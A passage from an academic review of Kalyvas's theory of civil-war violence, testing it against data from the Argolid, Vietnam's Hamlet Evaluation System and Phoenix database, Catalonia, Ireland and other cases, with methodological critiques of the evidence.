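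A more serious problem is that the estimate of 500 rebels includes men from outside the Argolid, while the 20 dead were local men. In a footnote, Kalyvas and Kocher gave about 500 as the full strength of the area's ELAS regiment, which recruited mainly from the Argolid and neighbouring Korinthia. If only half the regiment came from the Argolid, 8 percent of the local rebels and 6.2 percent of all local fighters died. Some fighters must also have joined partway through the year, so they were at risk for less time than the civilians.

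When Kalyvas and Kocher divided both sets of deaths by the total number of military-age men, they got 4.82 percent for civilians and 0.25 percent for fighters, a contrast they called "starker." But the figure for fighters is low mainly because there were few of them, and it doesn't measure how dangerous fighting was.

A weaker version of their argument holds up. About one in twenty civilian men of military age died within a year, so staying out was not safe, and even under the less favourable assumptions, fighting was not many times more dangerous. Kalyvas and Kocher concluded from lists of the victims and more than 150 interviews that the great majority of the dead civilians were not secret activists and had done little for either side beyond obeying whoever ruled their village. Most of the civilians the occupiers killed were trying to flee.

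They attribute this to the warnings, hiding places and escape routes that insurgents had and other people lacked. One Greek villager recalled a German raid that caught only the men who had nothing to do with the partisans, because the others regularly slept outside the village. In another case, a former Communist ignored a warning because he had left the party and thought he had nothing to fear. The Germans executed him, while the insurgents' active collaborators escaped.

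If joining was no more dangerous than staying out, it is puzzling that only about 800 men fought. Kalyvas and Kocher suggested that rebel groups often turn volunteers away because they can't arm or feed them. This may be right, but the regiment's later growth also fits the traditional view. It had 3,500 men in October 1944, many of whom had joined or been conscripted after the Germans left. ELAS could take more men by then, but joining had also become much less dangerous.

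The Argolid shows that people who want to survive do not always try to stay out of the conflict. A man who cared only about his own life might reasonably have joined an armed group, so joining is weak evidence of what he believed.

### A mixed region in the north

Kalyvas could not use the Argolid to test whether ethnic divisions make civil wars more violent, because it had no significant ones. In 2000 and 2001 he therefore did research in Almopia, a region in northern Greece that resembled the Argolid in many ways but was ethnically mixed and polarised. *The Dynamics of Violence in Civil War*, his report on this research, found considerably less violence there than in the south, even though the ethnic groups lived apart and disliked each other.

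He attributed most of the difference to how the two sides fought. They had different resources from their counterparts in the south, and the incumbents could move people out of the mountains and settle them near well-defended towns. That would have put more people under firm control, where his model predicts little killing. Ethnicity itself seemed to have almost no effect, or perhaps to reduce violence slightly where control was contested, because each group could deter the other.

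A comparison of two regions cannot separate the effect of ethnicity from the effects of their other differences, and Kalyvas warned against generalising from it. It is still evidence against the belief that ethnic hatred is enough to produce mass killing. Ethnicity could still matter in other ways, and Kalyvas wrote in his Greek article that ethnic divisions were the main reason people joined the collaborationist militias in the north, but not in the south.

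### The dispute among historians

In Greece, this research became part of a long public quarrel. In March 2004, Kalyvas and the political scientist Nikos Marantzidis published *Νέες Τάσεις στη Μελέτη του Εμφυλίου Πολέμου* in the newspaper Ta Nea, describing a new direction in research on the war. They wrote that younger scholars had lost interest in who was to blame and did not want to make heroes or demons of those who fought. According to Avgeridis's *Debating the Greek 1940s* (2017), the newspaper printed replies for about eight months, and the dispute continued elsewhere for more than ten years.

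Voglis and Nioutsikos argue that this "new wave" revived the question of blame. After 1949, the victorious right taught that the Communists had tried to seize power three times, beginning during the occupation. Voglis and Nioutsikos think the idea of a single civil war from 1943 to 1949 closely resembles that account. They object that treating the conflict as one war plays down the resistance to the Germans, who armed the militias and fought alongside them, and presents collaborators as victims of ELAS.

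Kalyvas started in 1943 because more than 90 percent of the Argolid's civil war deaths occurred during the occupation, and he argued that the right-wing terror that followed makes no sense without them. An internal Communist Party report that he found supports his high count of the left's victims. In it, an official in Corinth acknowledged more than 1,200 executions across the Argolid and Korinthia that the party could not justify. The Greek war crimes office attributed 1,450 deaths in the same area to the occupiers.

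Kalyvas conceded that he could not tell how much of the occupiers' violence arose from conflicts among Greeks, so his figures cannot show whether the period was mainly a civil war or a war of resistance. This does not affect the test of the model, which concerns where people died, not who was responsible for the war.

Two of the historians' other objections matter more for the theory. One is that a study of villages leaves out the wider war. The German sweeps of 1944, for example, changed control in many places at once, for reasons that had little to do with any one place. Kalyvas could compare how villages fared afterwards, but that does not explain why control changed.

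The other is that violence was only one influence on how people behaved. Voglis and Nioutsikos list others, including political beliefs, economic interests, personal ties and the resistance's ability to win people over. The Argolid test cannot rule these out because it mainly measures killing, not collaboration. The deaths could have followed exactly the pattern the model predicts even if many villagers helped ELAS out of conviction.

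Kalyvas did not claim that the rest of Greece followed the same pattern, though he saw no reason to assume the Argolid was an exception. He later called the Argolid a "limited setting" for testing his predictions.

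## South Vietnam's hamlet ratings and later tests of the model

Kalyvas had data on 57 villages in the Argolid. Data from South Vietnam allowed a much larger test, because the US military rated the security of the country's hamlets every month from 1967 to 1974. In *Aerial Bombing and Counterinsurgency in the Vietnam War*, Kocher, Pepinsky and Kalyvas (2011) had repeated measures of control for more than 10,000 hamlets.

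### The war in the countryside

The Vietcong, with direct support from North Vietnam, fought the South Vietnamese government. The United States fought on the government's side, with 184,000 military personnel in 1965 and 495,000 in 1968. Tufts University's *Vietnam*, a summary of research on the war's civilian deaths, describes many small, scattered fights over villages and few regular battles. American and government troops cleared villages of guerrillas, but the Vietcong could easily return once the troops left.

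The two sides killed in different ways. The Vietcong had strong intelligence networks in the South and tended to single out individuals. The historian Guenter Lewy estimated that the Vietcong assassinated 36,725 people and that military operations killed 250,000 South Vietnamese civilians. If both figures are roughly right, Vietcong assassinations made up about an eighth of these deaths, so a theory of selective violence doesn't explain most of the killing.

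The government's side relied on firepower. Kocher and colleagues cite a wartime estimate that 62 percent of the bomb tonnage dropped on Indochina between 1965 and 1971 fell on South Vietnam. They classify this bombing as indiscriminate, regardless of what the crews intended.

### How the ratings worked

The Secretary of Defense wanted a better measure of progress than the reports he was getting, and his staff created the Hamlet Evaluation System (HES). NARA's *List of Scanned Documentation*, a guide from the US National Archives to the surviving files, explains how it worked. Each month, the American adviser in each district graded every hamlet on 18 indicators. Nine concerned security, such as enemy attacks, assassinations and local defences, and nine concerned development, such as schools and economic progress. Each indicator earned from 1 point (worst) to 5 (best), and the total determined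 the hamlet's grade:

| Grade | Total points | Rough equivalent in the previous reporting system |
|---|---|---|
| A | 81–90 | Secure |
| B | 63–80 | Secure |
| C | 45–62 | Secure |
| D | 27–44 | Contested |
| E | 18–26 | Contested |
| VC | Not scored | Vietcong control |

This was a poor measure of control in Kalyvas's sense. A hamlet with top marks for security and bottom marks for development scored 54 points and got a C, as did a hamlet with good schools and no security. The South Vietnamese government's labels were closer to what he meant: secure night and day, secure by day only, contested, and Vietcong-controlled.

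In HES 70, a later American revision of the system, advisers reported facts instead of judgements, and a computer turned their answers into grades by a uniform rule. From 1971 the scoring gave more weight to political matters, including terrorism and the Vietcong's secret organisation. After the American advisers left in 1972, Vietnamese officials supplied the reports.

### How far to trust them

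In 1967 the US Army hired a research company, the Simulmatics Corporation, to check the original version. For the resulting *Hamlet Evaluation System Study*, Pool, Fowler and colleagues (1968) questioned advisers in 40 districts. They also sent students from Saigon University to interview 543 residents and 66 officials in 106 hamlets. The researchers turned the interviews into ratings of their own and compared them with the advisers' ratings. A correlation of 1 would mean that two sets of ratings rose and fell exactly together, and 0 that they were unrelated:

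| Advisers' ratings compared with | Security | Development | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamlet chiefs' accounts | 0.53 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Researchers' own ratings | 0.53 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| Residents' accounts | – | – | 0.07 |

Pool and colleagues concluded that the system was reasonably reliable for security trends but less so for development. This is generous, because a correlation of 0.53 means that the two sets of ratings share only about 28 percent of their variation. The two security figures are also not independent, because the researchers drew partly on what the chiefs had said. But the interviews were imperfect too, so the advisers may have been more accurate than the correlations suggest, and they were no more optimistic about security than the other sources.

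Advisers knew least about the most dangerous places. Of the eleven who considered security in their district low, seven visited fewer than 60 percent of their hamlets. In 70 percent of the districts, advisers said that their only information besides their own observations came from Vietnamese sources. Hamlets rated E or VC were too dangerous for the students to enter. The study therefore provides no evidence on how accurate the ratings were where the Vietcong were strongest, and some of the model's most important predictions are about those places.

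### What the ratings showed

*The Dynamics of Violence in Vietnam* (Kalyvas and Kocher 2009) used the HES to test those predictions. Selective killing by the Vietcong was most common in hamlets that they dominated without fully controlling. It was much less common where they had full control, where the two sides were evenly matched, and where the government was stronger. American and South Vietnamese forces bombed and shelled most heavily the hamlets that the Vietcong controlled completely. The two kinds of violence therefore mostly occurred in different hamlets, and the most contested hamlets had relatively little of either.

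Kalyvas had predicted this pattern, and it held in a country far larger than the Argolid and with a different history. It also undermines the common practice of using violence to map a conflict, because a hamlet with no killings might be under the firm control of either side, or under the control of neither.

Two weaknesses in the data could have produced part of the result. First, the original ratings counted assassinations against a hamlet's score, which would link killing to weak government control even if control had no effect on killing. This would not explain why the Vietcong killed so few people where they ruled fully, but the second weakness, poor reporting, might. Deaths in hamlets that advisers could not visit may never have been recorded.

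A simpler explanation for the bombing result than the model's is that commanders may have bombed Vietcong strongholds because enemy fighters were there, not to deter civilians from helping them. According to Kocher and colleagues, the bombing increased Vietcong control. Kikuta and colleagues objected to Kalyvas's own statistics on the grounds that armed groups may share control mainly where selective killing works well, and that objection also applies here.

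The evidence that control produces collaboration is indirect. The model predicts little killing in fully controlled hamlets because hardly anyone there helps the enemy. But a Vietcong-controlled hamlet could also have few killings because the government's supporters had fled to a town, or because the Vietcong had killed them a year earlier. In either case, control would have changed who lived in the hamlet without changing anyone's behaviour, and the pattern of deaths would look the same.

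### Selective killing in enemy territory

The South Vietnamese government's own selective violence, much of it under the Phoenix Program against the Vietcong's secret organisation, fits the model badly. Rex Douglass studied this violence with an extended version of the HES in an unpublished 2012 paper, which Kalyvas discussed in his review of later research. The government disproportionately targeted individuals in contested areas and in areas partly under Vietcong control, where, according to the model, villagers should have been too afraid of revenge to give the government any names.

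Douglass argues that they were even more afraid of bombs. A believable threat of indiscriminate attack can make people inform, and the government can then use the information to target individuals. He found that communities that gave more information suffered more selective violence but less indiscriminate violence.

The denunciation game shows how such a threat could work. With Kalyvas's values of 33 for the death of a rival and 100 for the villager's own life, if the government acts on half of all tips and the victim's family succeeds in taking revenge half the time, denouncing is worth 0.5 × (33 − 50), or −8.5, so the villager keeps quiet. But if silence raises his chance of dying in an air raid by ten percentage points, silence is worth −10, which is worse than −8.5, so he informs. The original game assumes that a villager who says nothing runs no added risk from the side that wants his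 information.

Israel also killed selectively in places it did not control. Ravi Bhavnani, Dan Miodownik and Hyun Jin Choi examined violence in Israel, the West Bank and Gaza from 1987 to 2005. When they combined the violence of both sides, selective violence was more frequent and more intense where one side was dominant but not in full control, as the model predicts. When they separated the two sides, only the Palestinian violence fitted the model. Israel used selective violence more often where Palestinians had greater control, and it committed most of the moderate amount of selective violence in areas of mixed control.

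They attributed this to the quality of Israel's information. Kalyvas's model assumes that the two sides are roughly comparable in power, and Israel was far stronger than the Palestinian factions. The computer simulation in *Three two tango*, which allowed for unequal power, also matched data from 2006 to 2008. The match is encouraging, but the simulation was designed around the same conflict, so a different war would be a better test.

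Evidence from the Colombian city of Barrancabermeja casts doubt on the model's account of where armed groups get their information. Gonzalo Vargas (2009) studied the years in which right-wing paramilitaries took neighbourhoods there from two guerrilla groups, the ELN and the FARC. As the model predicts, violence became more selective as the fight went on, especially on the paramilitaries' side. But the paramilitaries also killed selectively in neighbourhoods that the guerrillas still largely controlled. Their information came mainly from guerrillas who had changed sides and already knew the other side's people. In the model, fear of revenge keeps neighbours from informing, but it did little to protect anyone from these defectors.

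Vargas also found that the paramilitaries killed more people than the model predicts in areas they already controlled. Some of these killings protected a trade in stolen petrol and an extortion racket. Others were "social cleansing" or punishment for breaking the group's rules of conduct. The model assumes that armed groups kill to stop people from helping the enemy, but these killings had other purposes. The guerrillas relied more on kidnapping and seizing property than on killing, so a count of deaths understates how much they coerced people.

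Kalyvas accepted these results as reasons to extend the model. He suggested that long wars and frequent changes of control also spread information. This seems right, because a group that ruled a district two years ago may still know who its enemies there are. City life may spread information too, although that cannot explain the Vietnamese case.

Most of the cases that do not fit the model involve sides with good sources of information besides local civilians. The Vietcong and the Palestinian factions, which were weaker than their opponents, behaved much more as the model predicts. The Colombian guerrillas are an exception, since they killed selectively where they had little control and where the two sides were close to parity. Even so, it is reasonable to conclude that control affects what civilians volunteer more than it affects what a rich or well-informed armed group can find out. Obeying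 the local ruler is therefore a less reliable way for a villager to stay alive, because an enemy based elsewhere may still be able to identify him.

### Losing ground, and wars with front lines

Other researchers have studied changes in control rather than its level. In Angola, Jennifer Ziemke (2008) found that armed groups abused civilians more when they were losing territory. One explanation, close to Kalyvas's reasoning, is that a retreating group uses terror to prevent mass defection. Kristine Eck and Lisa Hultman offered another explanation, that rebels kill civilians to strengthen their bargaining position by making the government look unable to protect its people. Kalyvas pointed out that both explanations predict more killing when a group loses ground, so the timing of the deaths cannot distinguish between them.

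Laia Balcells (2010) examined the Spanish Civil War, where front lines separated the two armies and informers mattered much less. The first round of killings behind the lines was worst in communities where left and right had been nearly equal in prewar elections, whereas in Vietnam there was less killing where control was evenly balanced. Later killings in Spain were concentrated where the earlier ones had been, which suggests revenge. Political loyalties seem to matter more when armed groups do not need informers to identify their enemies.

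### Criminal gangs and newer studies

Scholars have also applied the model to organised crime. *The Enduring Influence of The Logic of Violence in Civil War* (2023), a review essay on Kalyvas's book, dates early examples by Arias, Moncada, Durán-Martínez and Lessing to 2013–15. The model appeals in this setting because someone living under a gang and considering calling the police faces much the same choice as a villager considering informing on the Vietcong, and has the same reasons to keep quiet.

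The comparison is weaker when it comes to why people are killed. Gangs may kill over debts, drug sales or insults, and researchers can learn little from such deaths about who informed on whom. The same problem arises in Barrancabermeja, where some of the paramilitaries' violence was criminal business. Police may also have an arrangement with a gang, which leaves residents no rival power to report it to. Murder rates by neighbourhood are therefore a poor test of the model unless researchers can separate the killing of suspected informers from other murders.

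Research on civil wars has meanwhile turned to the problem that control is not random. Liu (2024) estimated the effects of rebel control using distance from a neighbouring country that sponsored the rebels, reasoning that distance affects how much territory rebels hold but is not a result of how civilians behave. Kikuta and colleagues warned that being close to a sponsor may also make rebels stronger fighters, which could affect violence directly. They acknowledged that this may not undermine Liu's study, which concerns long-term political development.

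They also observed that empirical studies of violence, including Welsh (2023) and Weber (2024), focus on the overall relation between control and killing. Denunciation, the step that is supposed to connect the two, gets much less scrutiny.

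## The Phoenix list in Vietnam: denunciation for private reasons

Denunciation is hard to study because the people who do it hide it. In the book that contains *A Theory of Irregular War I*, Kalyvas reported that nobody he met in Greece would admit to denouncing anyone, though several people admitted to acts of violence. Armed groups also seldom leave records of it. The Phoenix Program in South Vietnam is an exception, because its staff left a database of about 73,700 people they suspected of working for the Vietcong.

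### How names reached the list

The Phoenix program began in 1968 as an attempt to coordinate dozens of separate efforts against the Vietcong's secret organisation of officials, tax collectors and couriers, rather than its soldiers. *Understanding Civil War Violence through Military Intelligence* (Douglass 2015) describes how the program collected names. District and province offices kept lists of suspects and sometimes maps of hamlets with the residents' names and photographs. Village chiefs, hamlet chiefs, policemen and militia leaders sat on the district teams, and many chiefs also ran their own informers. Clerks copied the files onto standard forms, and the National Police transferred the information to punch cards. Phoenix itself arrested nobody, and local militias and police made most of the arrests.

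The database covers July 1970 to December 1972. By the end, government forces had killed 15,438 of the suspects and captured 22,215. Another 12,103 had given themselves up, and 23,943 were still at large. About a third of those no longer at large had been identified by agents or informers, and just over half had not been on any blacklist beforehand. A unit could therefore kill or arrest someone and only afterwards report him as Vietcong.

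According to Kalyvas and Kocher, militias supplied the intelligence in nearly 56 percent of cases. Many militiamen served close to home, so they knew the people they named and had old quarrels with some of them.

### Creditors, sweethearts and business rivals

Mark Moyar interviewed American and Vietnamese officers for a history of the Phoenix program and collected stories of people denounced for private reasons. In one, an informer freed his family from three generations of debt by reporting its creditors as Vietcong. A South Vietnamese colonel said that men in one of the special units that relied on Phoenix information would court beautiful girls and accuse those who turned them down of belonging to the Vietcong. A CIA adviser recalled wondering whether a person on the blacklist was a real agent or just a business enemy of the province chief.

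Kalyvas called a denunciation political when the main motive is loyalty to a cause, and malicious when it is personal. Malicious denunciations are often false, but can be true. A wife who has known for years that her husband is a spy may report him only when she learns of his affair.

Officials knew about the problem but could not easily check the names, because checking takes time and independent sources, which are scarcest where control is contested. Making accusers speak openly would help, but few would then come forward. In the Iraqi town of Tal Afar, American commanders planned to ask local sheikhs about a list of 1,400 suspects, but dropped the idea because few sheikhs would vouch for or accuse anyone in front of other Iraqis.

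Stories like Moyar's cannot show how common malicious denunciation was. Stuart Herrington, who worked in Phoenix, insisted that the overwhelming majority of captures were based on tangible evidence, though he had an obvious interest in thinking so. Kalyvas and Kocher tried to answer the question quantitatively.

### Thirty-eight innocents for each agent

From the beginning of 1971, Phoenix staff marked a suspect as "confirmed" if three independent sources, or one they considered irrefutable, had identified him. Kalyvas and Kocher compared what happened to confirmed and unconfirmed suspects from then on:

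| Outcome | Confirmed | Unconfirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Killed | 366 | 10,341 |
| Captured | 109 | 16,392 |
| Defected | 17 | 7,801 |
| Still at large | 7,587 | 16,355 |
| Total | 8,079 | 50,889 |

Government forces killed or captured 6 percent of the confirmed suspects (475) and 53 percent of the unconfirmed ones (26,733). Kalyvas and Kocher thought confirmed suspects seemed safer, despite the stronger evidence against them, because most were real agents with the same means of escape as the Greek insurgents, while many unconfirmed suspects were innocent and had no such means.

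To estimate how many of the victims were innocent, they made three assumptions:

- Everyone on the list was either a real agent or innocent.
- All real agents ran the same risk of death or capture, whether confirmed or not, and so did all innocent people.
- The mix of agents and innocents explains the difference between the two groups. Among the unconfirmed there were 1.63 people killed or captured for each one at large, about 26 times the ratio among the confirmed. Kalyvas and Kocher assumed that the ratio of innocents to agents was also about 26 times higher among the unconfirmed.

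Let *v* be the share of real agents whom the forces killed or captured, and *n* the share of innocent people. Then

*v* × (confirmed agents) + *n* × (confirmed innocents) = 475

*v* × (unconfirmed agents) + *n* × (unconfirmed innocents) = 26,733

If agents were harder to catch than innocent people, the first line means that *v* can be at most about 6 percent. Only a small part of the 26,733 people could then have been agents, so most must have been innocent.

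Kalyvas and Kocher calculated the full range of possible solutions because there was one unknown too many for a single answer. In the solution most favourable to Phoenix, the forces caught 26,519 innocent people, nearly all of those on the list, and 689 real agents, about 2 percent. This is a ratio of 38 innocents to each agent. The ratio is 78 to one in a solution in the middle of the range, and in the least favourable solution only one victim was a real agent.

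The ratio depends heavily on the third assumption. Without it, the same equations allow a ratio as low as 13, provided that agents were no easier to catch than innocents.

For deaths alone, the most favourable solution is 8,811 innocents and 1,896 agents, a ratio Kalyvas and Kocher gave as about 4.7 to one. But this solution requires some 50,000 real agents on the list, while the figure of 38 requires about 32,000 on the same list. With 32,000 agents, the ratio for deaths would be about nine to one.

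### A blank that became a "no"

The figures might also mean only that confirmation took time. If every suspect entered the database unconfirmed, those who died early would have died before three sources named them. Kalyvas and Kocher could not rule this out, because the database lacks dates of entry and confirmation, but they gave two reasons to doubt it. First, staff kept gathering information about prisoners, so captured suspects should have been confirmed more often than dead ones, but fewer than 1 percent of the captured were confirmed, compared with 3.4 percent of the dead. Second, the gap between the two groups should have closed over time, but it was still wide in late 1972.

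Douglass found a simpler explanation that invalidates the estimate. Officials had used one form for suspects still at large and another for people whom the forces had already killed or captured, or who had surrendered. The second form did not record whether a person was confirmed. When the old files were converted to a modern format, these blanks became "no", so all 48,074 people on the second form appear as unconfirmed.

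The unconfirmed suspects therefore seem to have fared badly because most of them entered the database only after they had died, gone to prison or surrendered. This also answers both of Kalyvas and Kocher's replies, because most prisoners were on the form that did not record confirmation, and the error affected every month.

The gap between 6 and 53 percent that the estimate was meant to explain almost disappears in a rough calculation from the two sets of figures, limited to the 25,638 people whom officials listed while they were still at large. Of the 8,079 who were confirmed, 492 (6.1 percent) later died, surrendered or were captured. Of the other 17,559, about 1,200 (6.9 percent) did. Some of these later updates may themselves be mistakes, and Douglass thinks the data cannot support the comparison at all.

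The ratios of 38 and 4.7 to one should therefore be discarded. Phoenix may still have been inaccurate, but its error rate is unknown, and the case for widespread malicious denunciation has to rest on testimony from Vietnam and elsewhere.

### What each side gets

Such testimony is common. Kalyvas (2003), in *The Ontology of "Political Violence"*, drew on dozens of wars to argue that armed groups and local people produce violence jointly. Armed groups have weapons but want information about their enemies, which some local people provide to get rid of a rival. The resulting killings look political to outsiders.

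In 1942, during the Japanese occupation, eight prominent men were assassinated in the Philippine province of Iloilo. The historian Alfred McCoy traced all eight killings to prewar election contests between local factions. More recently, factions in Afghanistan accused their rivals of being Taliban or al-Qaeda so that the US Air Force would bomb them.

Private hatred is not enough by itself to cause killings. People in the Guatemalan town of San Pedro had competed bitterly over religion and politics for decades without killing each other. According to Benjamin Paul and William Demarest, who studied the town, this changed when the army recruited local agents and spies, who used their new power for revenge and money.

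Joint production adds private motives, which the debate over belief and survival tends to leave out. A man who reports his creditor as Vietcong may not care who wins the war and may be in no danger himself. Control still matters to him because it determines which armed group he can use and whether the creditor's family can retaliate.

How often people denounce others for private reasons is uncertain. Kalyvas conceded that his evidence was anecdotal, because nobody had measured local conflicts systematically across wars. Survivors may also find it easier to blame a neighbour than an army of strangers.

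### Local rivalry in Spain

In *Rivalry and Revenge* (2010), Laia Balcells measured local conflict in one region, Catalonia, and compared executions across all 1,062 of its municipalities during the Spanish Civil War. Most of the region was far from the front and under firm Republican control until early 1939, so the left-wing militias there faced no armed rival. They killed many people in some towns and nobody in others.

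She measured political competition by the vote in the election of February 1936, five months before the war:

competition = 1 − ((left % − right %) / 100)²

A town that split 50–50 scores 1, one that split 80–20 scores 0.64, and a unanimous one scores 0. The left executed more people in towns with higher scores. Balcells argued that local people could help the militias find and arrest victims or could obstruct them, and that they considered who would run the town after the war. Where the two camps were nearly equal, a few deaths could change which one had the majority. Where one camp was much larger, it had no need to kill, and the smaller camp could not have gained a majority without a massacre.

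Balcells's later book, also called *Rivalry and Revenge*, illustrates this with two towns under the same anarchist militia. In Puigcerdà, where the left had won narrowly, the local authorities helped the militiamen, who executed more than 30 people. In Bellver de Cerdanya, where the left was dominant, the authorities resisted them and three people died. Puigcerdà was the county town, so its size may explain some of the difference. The comparison across Catalonia is stronger because it accounts for population, union membership, distance from the front and other factors. Still, politics may already have been most bitter in evenly divided towns, in which case anger could have produced the same pattern as calculation.

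The rivalries in Spain were about local power, so they were not purely private, unlike disputes over a debt or a love affair. They also show that joint production does not depend on an irregular war. The militias could often identify right-wingers easily, but they still needed local help to get hold of them.

### Why killing the wrong people can still deter

Kalyvas argued that armed groups may avoid the backlash that indiscriminate violence provokes even if they often kill the wrong people, because deterrence depends on what people believe about the killings. A villager who hears that a neighbour was killed as a spy usually can't find out whether the neighbour was one. If he thinks the killers choose their victims with reasonable care, he will assume that the neighbour had done something and will avoid doing it himself. Kalyvas called this a perception of credible selection. An Algerian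 recalled that people were astonished to learn who the traitors were, but concluded that they must have been traitors because the rebels had executed them.

He thought this belief could survive many mistakes under three conditions. First, the armed group needs local agents, whose presence suggests that it is well informed. Second, these agents have to prevent the most obvious errors. In one Greek village, for instance, a rebel committee member ignored a young man who kept denouncing the brother of the girl he loved. Third, helping the enemy has to be secret, so that neighbours cannot easily tell who is guilty.

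The last condition is the most doubtful. Kalyvas stressed that little stays secret in a village, and noted that people can more easily guess the source of a denunciation when it comes from a personal feud. Neighbours may therefore be most likely to recognise a killing as mistaken in the very cases where a mistake is most likely. In Vietcong areas, one of the main complaints about abuse of power was the killing of people villagers knew to be innocent.

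Phoenix is a weak test of the idea because neither its inaccuracy nor its effect is well established. In his book, Kalyvas cited it as a campaign that was inaccurate but very effective. A year later, he and Kocher called it "actually counterproductive" in one footnote and acknowledged in another that they had no data on how its mistakes affected Vietcong recruitment. A Vietnamese village chief did recall that false accusations and extortion by officials drove many people to the Vietcong, even people who disliked the Vietcong.

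The evidence from Ireland at first looks better for Kalyvas, who needed a case in which a campaign against informers worked even though few of the people killed had informed. The historian Peter Hart compared the people whom the Irish Republican Army (IRA) punished as informers in 1916–23 with British intelligence records, and concluded that very few of those it killed had informed. He also quoted a 1921 British intelligence report, according to which the IRA's campaign against informers was highly effective even though all but one of the victims had given the British no information.

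But other historians dispute Hart's use of his sources and his conclusion that most of the victims were innocent. Intelligence files also don't list every informer, since a tip to a local policeman may never have reached them. If many of the victims had in fact informed, the IRA's success shows only that accurate killing deters, which is already accepted. Kalyvas found the same combination of error and deterrence in his Greek interviews, so it is plausible that inaccurate killing can also deter, but this has not yet been tested in a case where both the victims' guilt and the effect on everyone else are known.

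### Bounties and the Guantánamo detainees

A reward gives people a reason to accuse someone they have no grudge against. After the American invasion of Afghanistan in 2001, a campaign there and in Pakistan offered large bounties for anyone suspected of links to al-Qaeda or the Taliban. Kalyvas and Kocher cite a BBC report from February 2006 on 517 detainees at Guantánamo Bay, the American prison in Cuba. American forces had captured 5 percent of them, and others had handed over 86 percent in Afghanistan and Pakistan after the bounty campaign.

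The report also put the share who were not al-Qaeda fighters at 92 percent. Some of these detainees might still have fought for the Taliban or helped al-Qaeda in another way, so they were not necessarily innocent. The figures also do not show how many of the captors received money or knew that they had the wrong man. They do show how much the Americans relied on other people to tell them who the enemy was. Unlike the Greek committee member, a bounty hunter who sold a stranger did not have to live among the man's relatives afterward, so he had less reason to be careful.

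## Bombed hamlets in Vietnam and shelled villages in Chechnya

Most of the civilians who died in South Vietnam were killed in military operations, many of them by bombs and shells, and had not been targeted individually. Kalyvas argued that indiscriminate violence usually drives people to the other side rather than frightening them into collaborating.

### When obedience no longer keeps people safe

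Armies that punish whole villages often hope that the villagers will restrain the insurgents. In March 1944 the Germans announced in occupied Greece that after any act of sabotage they would hang three residents of the nearest village, unless someone caught the saboteurs within 48 hours or the villagers had actively tried to prevent the attack. The threat makes sense only if villagers know what the insurgents are planning, can influence them, and will survive informing on them.

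In the book that contains *A Theory of Irregular War I*, Kalyvas argued that these assumptions often fail. In April 1944, for example, partisans planned to ambush a German officer at Malandreni, a village in the Argolid. The villagers feared reprisals, so the local Communist secretary asked his superior to call off the ambush, but the superior asked whether he was representing the Germans. Informing on the partisans was no safer, because German troops usually left after a raid and the partisans came back.

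According to a German report from the occupied Soviet Union, an ordinary citizen might reason that either the Germans or the Bolsheviks would shoot him if he stayed with the Germans, but that he would probably survive if he joined the partisans. Insurgents who can protect people, as they did in the Argolid, can also withhold protection from those who displease them. The Vietcong, for example, sent some tax evaders for "reeducation" to hamlets that the government was shelling.

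Indiscriminate violence also makes people angry, and some want revenge. Kalyvas thought that anger leads to armed resistance only where people have an organisation to join. Left-wing groups in Argentina, for example, tried to provoke the army into repression that would start a revolution. The army terrorised the population, but it also destroyed the groups.

### Why armies do it anyway

Kalyvas's main explanation is that shelling a village takes fewer resources than punishing individuals, which requires informers, files and men on the spot. An American adviser in one South Vietnamese province reported that his side had fired half a million dollars' worth of howitzer ammunition at unobserved targets in a month. The province's whole intelligence budget was $300.

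Some commanders also misunderstand the war they are fighting, but ignorance cannot be the whole explanation, because many have known that reprisals backfire. Careers and rivalries matter too. South Vietnamese officers could look aggressive by shelling from a distance, while those who took their men into the field risked losing their commands after a defeat. The US Air Force had an interest in believing that bombing worked, and American advisers went home after six months or a year, often just as they began to understand their district.

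Kalyvas thought that these reasons could explain why indiscriminate violence starts, but not why it continues once its results are clear. He therefore predicted that armies would gradually become more selective. In Greece, the Germans killed more than 1,300 villagers in a wave of reprisals in December 1943. Their commanders then received orders to look for the perpetrators first, and the growth of the Greek militias gave them more local information. But the commanders never fully carried out the orders, and in Vietnam the Americans kept bombing populated areas while the Phoenix program targeted individuals. Armies may learn to kill selectively without giving up indiscriminate violence, which is easier.

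### When it should work

Kalyvas expected indiscriminate violence to succeed where insurgents cannot protect anyone. He assumed that civilians help whichever side keeps them safest, which gives four cases:

| | Insurgents protect civilians | Insurgents fail to protect them |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbent kills selectively | Unclear | Civilians help the incumbent |
| Incumbent kills indiscriminately | Civilians help the insurgents | Civilians help the incumbent |

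In October 1941 German troops burned two villages in northern Greece, Ano and Kato Kerdilia, and shot all 207 male inhabitants after a small partisan group killed some German soldiers. Men from the surrounding villages formed militias, kept the partisans out and handed a few of them to the Germans. Resistance in the area died away that winter. A woman from a neighbouring village, whose uncle had led the partisans, told Kalyvas that the people of Kerdilia would have skinned her uncle alive if they had found him.

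German reprisals in 1943–44 did not have this effect. Kalyvas attributed the difference to the insurgents' organisation, which by then was strong enough to protect supporters and punish informers. The comparison is useful because the occupier and the method were the same. But by 1944 Germany was losing the war, which gave people another reason not to side with it.

Guatemala is his leading example of success. The army massacred villagers in areas where the rebels were active, and the rebels could not stop it. Civilians who had helped the rebels then switched to the army's side.

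Kalyvas called his argument a conjecture because nobody had systematically compared places with and without such violence. Testimony is a poor substitute for that comparison because a man who joined the insurgents after a massacre may tell an interviewer why, but researchers seldom hear from people who considered joining and were too frightened.

### Bombing and control in 1969

Kocher and colleagues made such a comparison using data on American bombing and ratings of South Vietnamese hamlets. They counted a hamlet as bombed if an air attack fell within 2 kilometres of its centre. They measured control on a five-point scale based on how active Vietcong military units were nearby.

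American aircraft bombed hamlets under full Vietcong control about ten times as often as those under full government control. Bombed hamlets would therefore have more Vietcong activity even if the bombing had no effect. To account for this, Kocher and colleagues grouped hamlets by their rating in July 1969, noted which ones aircraft bombed in September, and looked at all of them again in December.

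Of the hamlets under full Vietcong control in July, 74 percent of those bombed were still under full Vietcong control in December, compared with 51 percent of unbombed hamlets. Of those under moderate Vietcong control in July, 39 percent of the bombed hamlets were contested or under government control by December, compared with 50 percent of the unbombed ones. The difference remained when Kocher and colleagues matched bombed hamlets with unbombed ones that had similar populations, wealth, terrain and earlier levels of control.

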